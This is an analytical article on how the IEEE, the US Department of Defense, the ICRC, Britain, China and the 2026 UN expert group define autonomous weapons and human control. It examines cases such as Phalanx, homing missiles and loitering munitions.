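# Disputed definitions in the debate on autonomous weapons: autonomy, target selection and human control

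## What the IEEE said was confused in 2016

In the most common usage, an autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. People disagree about whether this includes a gun that shoots down incoming shells by itself, what counts as selecting a target, and how much a person must still do for the weapon to count as under human control. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing whether to restrict AWS by treaty, and the parties to a treaty would need to be able to tell which weapons it covers.

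Most of that discussion takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 and agreed in December 2016 to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. UN documents call the weapons under discussion lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's full name, given in the *AutoPractices toolkit*, a guide to human involvement in military AI, refers only to "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS, so states could start talks without having agreed which weapons they were discussing.

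Engineers joined the argument in the same month, when the IEEE published Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for public discussion on 13 December. The IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) is a professional body with over 400,000 members that also writes technical standards. Its Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems had gathered more than a hundred people from research, law, philosophy, government and business. They worked in committees, one for each of the document's eight sections. Each committee named "issues", gave the background to each one and offered "candidate recommendations", on which the public could comment until 6 March 2017. The IEEE counted over eighty issues in the document and more than two hundred pages of feedback.

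The sixth section, "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems", covers eleven issues in twelve pages, including covert use, the escalation of conflicts and gaps in engineers' codes of conduct. The second issue is definitions. In its heading, the committee complained that confusion over terms in AI, autonomous systems and AWS was getting in the way of "more substantive discussions about crucial issues".

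### In, on and out of the loop

The committee singled out the term "loop" as unclear. Writers on military automation often use it for a sequence in which a weapon detects something, a person or a program decides whether to attack it, and the weapon fires. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon fires by itself unless a person watching stops it. A human *out of* the loop cannot step in after activation.

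A person on the loop may have very little to do. The IEEE committee cited four defences already in service, C-RAM, Phalanx, NBS Mantis and Iron Dome, which intercept incoming missiles, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Because they detect, evaluate and respond within seconds, the committee judged that an operator can hardly supervise them meaningfully, beyond deciding when to switch them off. It called this arrangement "supervised autonomy", a label it attributed to the US Department of Defense.

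The term "loop" has remained unsettled since. Annett and Giordano (2026) were still rebuilding the model in April 2026, in *Losing the Loop*, a two-part article from the US National Defense University. They worry that AI systems that direct and generate action, unlike older ones that only analysed data, can erode the decision loop that the phrase depends on.

### The argument about definitions

The IEEE committee began by saying that people often cite the lack of clear definitions as a reason for not moving toward any international control of AWS. This is a weaker claim than saying that missing definitions are the real obstacle, since a government that does not want a treaty can always object that the terms are not clear yet. The committee named no government that had done so. Its reading list for this issue ranges from philosophers on free will to a standard for automated driving and a 1978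 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, but includes no record of the Geneva talks. The chapter therefore doesn't show how much of the difficulty was genuine rather than a pretext.

People disagree about whether any machine is autonomous yet, because they define the word differently. A philosopher may reserve it for a being that governs itself by its own reasons. No weapon does that, so under this definition autonomous weapons are science fiction and there is nothing to regulate. An engineer may use the word for any system that runs without an operator's input, and navies have had weapons like that for decades. One delegate can therefore insist that autonomous weapons do not exist and another that they are already in service, even if both agree on the facts.

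The committee tried to resolve the confusion by arguing that the autonomy that should concern people is no more complicated than a chess program's. The programmer does not choose a good move for every possible position in advance. Instead, the program chooses when a position comes up, and often makes a different move from the one its programmer would have made. A weapon is autonomous in the same sense if it responds to situations for which no person has decided the response in advance. This sense of autonomy does not depend on whether the machine has a will or understands what it is doing. By this definition, autonomous weapons are possible, since the designers of Phalanx did not decide separately about each missile it might face.

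The comparison with chess establishes that the relevant kind of autonomy is ordinary, but it is too loose to be much use as a definition on its own. Someone who lays a landmine hasn't decided about each person who will step on it either, and few people want to call a landmine autonomous. Chess is also a poor guide to the risk, because its board is closed and its rules are complete. In its issue on predictability, the same committee warned that simulations may miss circumstances of use and that an adversary will adapt.

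The IEEE committee then considered the weapon's functions separately. A weapon might search for targets autonomously but leave the choice of which ones to attack to a person, or the other way round. Its owner might or might not let it fire in self-defence when its software classifies the platform as under attack. Within each function, human and machine decisions can also be combined in intermediate ways. If this is right, the question of whether a weapon is autonomous is badly formed, and one has to ask instead which functions a person has handed over, and how completely.

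That is more precise, but it makes a rule harder to draft, because a rule needs a line between the weapons it covers and those it does not. The GGE faced this problem in its consultations of June and July 2021. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists nine written contributions from that year on how far "fully", "semi" and "partially" autonomous systems can be distinguished, including those from the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Non-Aligned Movement.

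The committee also wanted definitions to focus on how people control the weapons rather than on the technology, because the stakes are humanitarian and geopolitical. A definition that names a type of sensor or a method of machine learning soon goes out of date. How much this focus helps depends on whether anyone can describe human control clearly, and the committee's own best example suggests that this is hard.

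### A permission that arrives late

If a weapon with a human in the loop finds a target and asks its operator for permission to fire, how much time can pass before the situation has changed too much for the operator's approval to count? The IEEE committee thought a delay of under a second would probably be acceptable in most cases, but left open whether several minutes would be.

The delay matters because the scene can change before the weapon fires. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second, so the scene is still roughly the one the operator was asked about. In three minutes the vehicle covers 2.5 kilometres, and it may have left an empty road and entered a town. The operator approved an attack on the vehicle, but not in that place or near those bystanders.

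A fixed time limit is the obvious remedy, but the right limit varies a great deal. Permission to attack a tank parked in a desert might stay valid for an hour, while permission to attack a car in traffic could be out of date in seconds. The alternative is to check whether the situation has changed, and the committee saw a problem with either way of doing this. If the operator has to check again, the extra mental load comes at the worst possible moment. If the weapon checks, its program needs a threshold for how much change cancels the attack. Although the weapon can only cancel, whenever it does not, it has in effect judged that the human decision still applies to a scene the human never saw. This is part of the judgment that keeping a human in the loop was supposed to reserve for a person.

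The committee also asked whether permission to fire at a target allows the weapon to keep attacking until it has destroyed that target, or whether each clearance comes with a limit on time or ammunition. If the first shot at a vehicle misses and the vehicle drives off, it is unclear whether the same clearance allows the weapon to pursue it an hour later.

A weapon that needs permission for every shot and a weapon that can act all day on a single approval given that morning both have a "human in the loop", because the phrase means only that someone approved something at some point. Elsewhere in the chapter, the committee asked for tamper-proof equipment to store authorization signals, which would at least show when the operator gave approval. But the committee did not supply a rule for deciding whether that approval still held when the weapon fired.

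### What the committee recommended

The IEEE committee offered two candidate recommendations on definitions. The first was to use "autonomy", when discussing AWS, only to mean delegating decisions to a machine. Because people may delegate some functions more fully than others, writers should state precisely how operator and weapon share control. The second was to hold a joint workshop, including humanitarian organizations and militaries, to study authorization scenarios like the ones above and work out ethical best practice. The results would then be promoted through professional bodies and international law.

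The restricted sense of "autonomy" is a sensible proposal because it drops the connotations of free will and implies a human who delegates. It also shifts the difficulty to the meaning of "effective control". The committee said that the consequences of delegation depend on which decisions operators keep under such control, but it did not explain what makes control effective.

The committee was writing about this confusion over terms, but its own draft contains similar slips. It calls the weapon in the late-permission example an "automatic weapons system", and a few paragraphs later it says that an automatic system can be autonomous in some of its functions. In the issue about predictability, it writes "AWS" in the executive summary and "an automated weapons system" in the chapter.

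"Meaningful human control" is the more serious case. The chapter recommends it from the first page, and the committee wanted to prohibit AWS that operate without it, but the chapter never defines it. The closest it comes is requiring a commander to be "present and situationally aware" of circumstances on the ground as they unfold. That is a condition for control, but it leaves open, for example, whether a commander watching a video feed on another continent counts as present, or what the commander must be able to do with the awareness. In another passage the committee listed "appropriate human judgment", "effective human control" and "meaningful human control" as if they marked the same limit, although US policy uses a version of the judgment wording and campaigners prefer to speak of control.

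The IEEE committee asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, but it also accepted that commanders may deploy defensive autonomous weapons systems against objects such as incoming missiles. It acknowledged that the operators of such defences can do little once the system is running. These positions are consistent only if switching the system on counts as control over every interception that follows, and the committee did not say whether it does.

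### What the IEEE did next

*A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* came first. Jordan, Day and Ingram prepared it for the Global Initiative in October 2017 to make terms consistent across the IEEE's committees. They searched journal literature from 1970 onward for definitions, chose the most cited or most comprehensive ones, and sorted them into columns for ordinary language, computing, engineering, government and social science, and philosophy.

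The entry for "autonomy" gives widely different definitions across disciplines. In the computing column, a program is autonomous with respect to its user if it can choose an action without the user's intervention, a test Phalanx easily passes. In the philosophy column, to be autonomous is to be one's own person, which no weapon is. The engineering column quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who held that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can bear responsibility for what it does. By that definition, a weapon cannot be autonomous if its user is responsible for its actions. The 2016 committee had asked for design features and logs that would let others hold the user culpable, so its restricted sense of the word is incompatible with Sparrow's. The entry for "control" has less content. Its engineering column contains only a request for suggestions, and its government column deals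 with workplace hazards and fume hoods.

Jordan and colleagues did not choose among the competing definitions. They described the definitions in their glossary as a repository of possibilities, neither definitive nor mandatory. The glossary is useful for showing where the disagreements lie, but it does not provide the consistent and standardized definitions that the weapons committee had called for.

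The IEEE released Version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2017, according to its *EADv2 Feedback*, a collection of public comments on that version. The executive summary of Version 2 kept the format of issues and candidate recommendations. The First Edition, which appeared in 2019 and was meant as the finished work, dropped the weapons chapter and has eleven chapters on other subjects. The editors explained in the acknowledgements that they had left out three committees' chapters "for timing reasons", including the one on AWS, and thanked Peter Asaro for leading that committee. They added that the IEEE might publish the chapters later, once it had reviewed and accepted them. The First Edition's executive summary keeps some of the 2016 language in a general form. It urges governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to autonomous systems, and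 to ensure "effective human control" over them.

Work on weapons continued in separate groups under the IEEE Standards Association, which develops the organization's standards. An independent group produced a report on the ethical and technical challenges of AWS in 2021. Its successor was the Research Group on Issues of AI and Autonomy for Defence Systems. Ingvild Bode, who studies how norms on the use of force change, served as a co-chair, according to a biographical note in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. In October 2024, the group produced the IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle*. *A Framework* sets out a way to identify the technical considerations that follow from legal requirements and to work out human responsibility throughout a system's life. It extends the 2016 advice to look at human control before technology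 by also covering decisions that people make long before a weapon is fired.

People were still making this complaint in 2026. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed the lack of any agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In October, Warner and Romansky (2026) called for a common way to talk about military AI across armed services, government agencies and countries in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*. Their subject is much wider than one class of weapons, and even the best definition of AWS would cover only a small part of it.

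## Which weapons count as autonomous: the rival definitions

The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) have officially defined autonomous weapons by what they do once someone has switched them on. A weapon that then picks a target and attacks by itself is autonomous, however simple its software. Britain and China have put forward official definitions that require much more, such as understanding what a commander wants or having no off switch. As a result, a gun that has protected warships since 1980 is an autonomous weapon under American policy but was not one under British doctrine.

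### The American definitions

The US definition first appeared in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. In January 2023, the department replaced it with a revised directive under the same title and number. Under the revised directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets" and needs no "further intervention" from an operator.

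The Directive's definition also covers "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which let operators stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. These weapons still count as autonomous because they can go ahead with an attack if the supervisor does nothing.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target, provided that the operator still decides which targets to attack. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles whose seekers find the target only after launch. For these, the department relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker detects only targets the operator chose.

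The 2012 definitions were nearly identical, but they had "human operator" where the 2023 text has "operator", and "human-supervised" where it has "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the missing word. The 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so the change does not let a machine be the operator, though it might suggest that. The Department of Defense had also defined an operator as a person in 2012, so "human" was already redundant.

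Two less noticed changes probably matter more. One is to the definition of "target selection". In 2012 the term meant the *determination* that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 it became the *identification* of a target for engagement. A determination sounds like a decision, and one could argue that a machine following a preset rule never makes decisions, but it is harder to deny that a machine identifies things.

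The 2023 text also explains "specific target group", which the earlier glossary left undefined. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, is not. Without this limit, an operator could "select" every tank of a certain model, send out a weapon to look for them, and call the weapon semi-autonomous.

The definition of a target group does not resolve some difficult cases. Tan imagines a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt them one by one as members of the group the operator selected. This is the same problem of the late permission that the IEEE committee described.

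Some weapons also fit both of the main definitions. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, but semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The Directive deals with this overlap by requiring extra review for any weapon with an autonomous mode that its users intend to use, whatever other modes it has.

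### Which weapons need senior review

The Pentagon's policy bans no type of weapon, as an article in Lawfare explains. It determines which weapons must pass a review on top of the usual procurement rules. Many people misread the original Directive. According to a War on the Rocks article by a former member of the Pentagon office that rewrote it, campaigners outside the department seemed to believe that it was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside thought that the policy prohibited them.

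This senior review takes place twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first review requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or request further input. They also require a legal review and realistic testing.

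The Department of Defense exempted four classes of weapon in 2023:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, and that target only objects (*materiel*), not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
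- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some electronic jamming.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new. The weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made armed ground robots easier to develop. In 2012 the department had also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing targets if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 text omits this requirement, but a weapon designed to choose targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and so would need review.

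An autonomous weapon that targets people fits none of the exemptions, but the reviewers can approve it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause omits that exception, though the armed services must separately review the legality of every such weapon. The Directive does not cover mines, so the department does not have to explain whether a landmine counts as autonomous.

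### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive. The department must also now review it every year. Tan described the update as pending in late July, and it is not clear whether the department met the deadline. The definitions discussed here are those of January 2023.

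According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the policy's existing review process into law. The draft would also require a record of each system's target selection data and logic, and a repository of failures and near misses. The department can currently change its review process itself, so a statute would matter even if it left the definitions unchanged.

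In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Tan mentions the dispute as evidence that the Directive's definitions have entered mainstream debate, but cites neither side as relying on their wording, and "fully autonomous" is not a term in the Directive. The documented disagreement was about permitted uses, and little evidence suggests that it depended on how the Pentagon defines a weapon. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the June memorandum dealt with suppliers more directly, by barring companies from disabling models already deployed.

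Some analysts want the update to cover more than physical weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs drones can itself "select and engage" targets. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can do so without further intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

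This follows the Directive's functional logic, and it would close a gap if commanding software chose the targets and each drone only flew where it was sent. But Bondar and Mande extend the scope to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", a much wider category that could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes decision-support software, which informs a decision to use force, from an autonomous weapon, which applies the force itself.

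### The ICRC's definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, defined an autonomous weapon in 2016 as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". By this it meant selecting targets (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking them) and attacking them (using force to neutralize, damage or destroy them). Its 2026 definition, which Sari quotes, is shorter but still based on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention.

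The ICRC deliberately chose a definition that includes some existing weapons. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) quotes the ICRC's reasoning that people can then study real weapons and work out what makes some of them acceptable. The ICRC therefore treats calling a weapon autonomous as the start of an assessment, which may find the weapon lawful.

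The US definition closely resembles the ICRC's but includes the words "once activated" and "further", which imply that a person did something earlier, such as choosing the area and the type of target. The ICRC's phrase "without human intervention" has no such qualification. Taken literally, it would exclude every weapon that a person had programmed and launched, which is plainly not what the ICRC means.

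### The British and Chinese thresholds

British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight. Britain's 2016 statement to the CCW went further, requiring the weapon to understand what its commander intended and, perhaps more importantly, why. A weapon that merely followed rules within set parameters would not qualify.

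China's 2018 paper to the same forum listed five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- lethality, meaning a large enough payload to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control at any point in carrying out the task;
- no way to terminate the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

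Since a weapon must meet all five criteria, adding an off switch is enough to exclude it. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would already break the IHL rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, so a ban on LAWS in this sense would add little to existing law. China's own military used a much broader definition in 2011, describing a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

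Neither text necessarily reflects the state's present position. Taddeo and Blanchard report that by 2022 Britain had adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system as one that decides and acts to reach desired goals within defined parameters, but had not withdrawn its earlier definitions, which set different requirements. Neither Britain nor China blocked the description of LAWS that the GGE adopted by consensus in September 2026.

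### Three weapons

The table applies these definitions to a close-in defence gun, a homing missile and a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target to crash into.

| Weapon | US Directive (2023) | ICRC (2016) | Britain (2016 and 2018) | China (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx defence gun | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not LAWS |
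| Homing missile fired at a target a person chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, but doubtful if it locks on after launch | Not autonomous | Not LAWS |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not LAWS |

According to Sari, Phalanx carries out the whole engagement without operator input, from searching for a threat to checking whether it has hit it. That makes it autonomous by both functional definitions. On a crewed ship it would still be exempt from senior review in the United States, because it shoots at objects under an operator's supervision. It does not count as autonomous under the British definition, because it cannot understand a commander's purpose, or under the Chinese one, because its crew can switch it off.

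Whether a homing missile counts as autonomous can depend on when it finds its target. If the seeker locks on before launch, a person has chosen that particular object and the missile only follows it. If the seeker starts looking after launch, it may find something else. The Pentagon still classes a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous because of the procedures for firing it. Under the ICRC's wording, this missile searches for and detects a target by itself, so one could reasonably call it autonomous.

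The Israeli Harpy has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Tan considers it "arguably" autonomous under the US definition. The operator chooses a class of target, enemy radars, and the Harpy finds the individual one. Under that definition this is autonomous selection, because a class isn't a specific target group. The classification could change with the mission, however, because a crew that sent a Harpy against one known radar, where no other was transmitting, could claim to have selected the target themselves. In the Chinese scheme it wouldn't matter whether the crew could recall the Harpy, since a weapon that attacks only radars is not indiscriminate.

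The Harpy also shows that the word "select" is ambiguous, and Sari finds no authoritative meaning for it. If selecting includes the operator's choice of a class of targets, such as radars, a person always does part of it. If it means only finding the individual radar, the machine does all of it, but the definition then leaves out the operator's contribution. Sari concludes that definitions should focus on how tasks are divided between the operator and the system.

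### Is a high threshold defensible?

The practical case for a high threshold is that it excludes existing defences such as Phalanx. More than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it, and few of them would sign a treaty that might outlaw it. By August 2020, thirty states had endorsed a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons, which might cover Phalanx if the definition does. A high threshold also lets governments set limits before a technology arrives, an advantage that Taddeo and Blanchard concede.

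Critics object that such definitions may describe nothing that exists. France's 2016 definition even included the statement that LAWS "do not currently exist". A government can then renounce autonomous weapons and keep building them under another name. Britain, for example, said it had no plans to develop such weapons. The campaign group Article 36 complained that this assurance sounded progressive but placed no limit on increasing autonomy. Britain's 2011 wording drew a similar objection in an article from Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre, because it seemed to require something close to general artificial intelligence.

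The claim that nothing could meet the British threshold is now harder to defend. In 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard thought AI very unlikely ever to acquire the necessary understanding. AI agents now take a loosely worded goal and work out the steps for themselves, and Tan describes a company, Scale AI, promoting "agentic warfare" on this basis. Philosophers can debate whether such an agent understands its instructions, but understanding is a poor test for a treaty because a government that wanted to keep a weapon out of the category could always deny that the weapon understood anything.

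In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande also set a high threshold for autonomy, but they apply it loosely. They say nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its own route, navigates without GPS, and finds and strikes its target. Later in the paper, they say Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

There are better ways to protect Phalanx from restrictions than setting a high threshold for autonomy. In 2017 Norway excluded highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time, a description that fits a ship's defence gun much better than a wandering drone. The Pentagon counts Phalanx as autonomous but exempts weapons of its kind from extra review. Both approaches separate the question of what a weapon is from the question of whether to restrict it. Supporters of a high threshold can fairly reply that a treaty might not keep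 the two questions separate, and that an exemption is easier to negotiate away than a definition. But those risks are a reason to draft the exemption carefully, and a gun that picks its own targets should still count as autonomous.

### An attempt at a neutral definition

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions from ten states, the ICRC and NATO. They found four recurring aspects: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose of deploying the weapon. They particularly object to treating autonomy and control as opposites, as the French definition does by equating autonomy with having no link to the chain of command. A weapon may be able to operate without a person and still be under human control, so how much control to keep is a separate choice.

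Only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning. Taddeo and Blanchard regard its omission as a serious gap, even in the US and ICRC texts, because a weapon that keeps learning after approval is no longer the weapon that the reviewers tested. The Pentagon addresses part of this problem outside its definition by requiring a new senior review if changes to an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms take it beyond what the reviewers approved.

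Their own definition starts from an artificial agent that can change its internal states to pursue a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment, such as the values in a neural network. The agent may also be able to adapt, which they define as changing the rules by which it moves from one state to the next. It counts as an autonomous weapon if people deploy it to use kinetic force against a person or object and it can "identify, select or attack the target" without another agent intervening. A landmine doesn't qualify, because it only reacts to a trigger. Both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn can qualify.

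Taddeo and Blanchard call this definition value-neutral, but the word "or" could make it broader than the US and ICRC definitions, which require a weapon to select *and* attack. If any one of the three functions is enough, a homing missile counts as an autonomous weapon, since it steers itself to the target after a person has chosen it. Armed forces have used such missiles for decades, and a government asked to accept the definition would want to know what rule would follow from it.

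## How the UN expert group agreed on a description in 2026

The GGE also had to choose between "or" and "and". From 2024 to 2026 it worked on a *rolling text*, a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. The draft began with a description of LAWS. The group called this a *characterization* because, unlike a legal definition, it would not bind states. On 4 September 2026, the last day of its mandate, the group adopted a characterization by consensus in paragraph 25 of report CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

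The law scholar Aurel Sari quotes the main sentence of the group's description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as at least one weapon combined with technological components, all "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It must be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life" and with no intervention from a person operating it. Three sub-paragraphs cover targets that people set in advance (A), non-lethal use (B) and later changes to the description (C).

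### Four versions of one sentence

The research service of the US Congress (CRS 2025) records the wording the group provisionally agreed on in November 2024. The December 2025 version comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and Sari quotes the June 2026 wording in his paper on target selection.

| Version | How the parts belong together | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination" | parts "enable the system to identify and/or select, and" engage |
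| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can identify, select, and engage" |
| June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "can identify, select, and engage" |
| September 2026 (adopted) | "operating together" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" |

The 2024 wording covered any weapon that identified *or* selected a target by itself and then engaged it. Like Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, this could cover a homing missile, because its seeker identifies the target again in flight. By December 2025, the wording required a weapon to identify, select and engage the target by itself, which excludes the missile.

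The adopted wording might also exclude some weapons that worry people more. Suppose software marks ten vehicles as tanks, an officer confirms this for all ten, and the weapon then decides which three to destroy. The weapon selects and engages targets, which was enough to count as a LAWS in 2024. Under the adopted wording, one could argue that it is not a LAWS because the officer took part in identifying the targets.

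### Which equipment is part of the weapon

The dispute over "functionally integrated" was about how much equipment to count as part of the weapon. Sari argues that under that wording, a component belonged to the system only if the weapon could not work without it. In his example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data.

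Delegations argued about the phrase at a meeting on the afternoon of 31 August (United Nations, 2026, transcript). Mexico wanted to keep it because it made clear that the parts need not be physically joined. Britain objected that it had no understood definition. In den Bosch replaced it with "operate together", which he said conveyed the same meaning without leaving room for different interpretations.

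Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Engineers normally design the necessary parts of a weapon to be used in it, but equipment can operate together much more loosely. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one drone might spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere might classify it, and any of several launchers might fire. A minute later, different parts of the network could be doing each job. The combination that makes up the autonomous weapon would then change from one attack to the next, and nobody could be sure in advance which parts it would include.

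Sari also worries that paragraph 25 could widen legal reviews. The paragraph depends on capability, so a sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, obliges its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful, so they might now have to review surveillance equipment too. Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

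The grammar of the adopted sentence partly addresses his point. The singular "is capable" refers to the combination, so a radar that can only identify targets is not a LAWS by itself. Australia also told the meeting that it did not understand the text to cover decision-support systems that only provide information to a LAWS. But the radar still becomes part of any combination it joins, and the chair did not include Australia's view among the understandings he recorded for the group. Paragraph 25 would give a government lawyer little help in deciding what to review.

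### Capability and loss of life

"Is capable of" means much the same as "can". Some states wanted a test based on a system's purpose, which both wordings exclude. India proposed "designed to". China asked to limit the description to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", so that a device for marking or lighting up targets would not qualify just because it might hit someone. In den Bosch refused, pointing out that the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun had proved a very effective anti-tank weapon.

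The chair's draft of 31 August briefly dropped "can", and Russia, Britain and Ireland asked for it to be restored. Ireland feared that describing components that "operate together to" identify a target would suggest that the designers intended them to do so. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, the chair stated for the record, hours before adoption, that "is capable of" applies to everything after it and that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter.

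The Pentagon, by contrast, classifies a weapon partly by what its users intend. A capability test is also likely to cover defensive weapons. Czechia had asked the group to avoid wording that would automatically cover air and missile defences, but a gun that can destroy a missile can usually kill the crew of an aircraft too, so Phalanx is probably a LAWS under paragraph 25.

Lethality was the most contentious part of the sentence. In the versions of December 2025 and June 2026, the word "lethal" appeared only in the name of the weapons. Sub-paragraph B of the December text added that a LAWS is still a LAWS when used only to injure people or damage objects. Several states wanted the main sentence to mention lethality as well, and the chair proposed adding "with lethal force". Panama asked whether the description would then exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb but did not kill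 them. Austria, Cuba and Nigeria thought the addition contradicted sub-paragraph B.

In den Bosch told delegates that he needed the words to get consensus, and asked only whether they could live with the text. He also resisted describing the result of an attack, because nobody knows the result until afterwards. The group still adopted the phrase "in a way that results in loss of life".

Under the chair's recorded understanding, this phrase does not exclude attacks that kill nobody, although it would if taken alone. The capability has to extend to the manner of engagement, so a loitering munition that could kill is still a LAWS when it destroys an unattended radar.

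### A formation or a class of targets

People always decide something before an autonomous weapon attacks, so the group had to settle which decisions exclude a weapon from the description. In December 2025 the draft provided only that a system still fits the description even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. By the summer of 2026, sub-paragraph A also excluded a system if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or group of targets, that it will engage.

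Suppose scouts find twelve tanks parked in a wood, and a commander sends loitering munitions to destroy those twelve. Under the understanding that the chair recorded on 4 September, the characterization does not cover the munitions, because personnel have picked out a particular formation. Suppose instead that the commander loads the same munitions with a target profile, a description of that model of tank that their sensor data must match, and sends them to search a valley. The characterization then applies, because the commander has chosen only a class of targets and the munitions select which tanks in that class to attack.

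The Pentagon drew almost the same line in 2023, when it explained what it meant by a "specific target group". In the UN version, however, the exception does not fit well with the main sentence, because the main sentence describes what a system can do, while the exception depends on what people decided before a particular attack. The same munition can be a LAWS in the valley but not in the wood, and someone reviewing it before purchase cannot know which missions commanders will give it.

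The chair's examples also help clarify "select", for which Sari found no authoritative meaning. Choosing a class does not count as selecting a target, but choosing a formation does, even if the munitions determine which tank is hit first. Bangladesh objected to leaving that choice to the machine. It wanted "a group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each target. Panama, Colombia and the ICRC also preferred that word order. At the opening meeting that morning, the chair, In den Bosch, had explained why he chose "specific group of targets" (United Nations, 2026). He argued that the word "group" is superfluous if people must determine every member individually.

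Brazil and Ireland objected to the exception for a different reason. They argued that a person's earlier assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. The same problem arises with the IEEE's late permission, but here it affects which weapons the rules cover. If the twelve tanks drive off and the munitions catch up with them two hours later beside a column of refugees, the munitions would still seem to be exempt because the commander picked out the formation.

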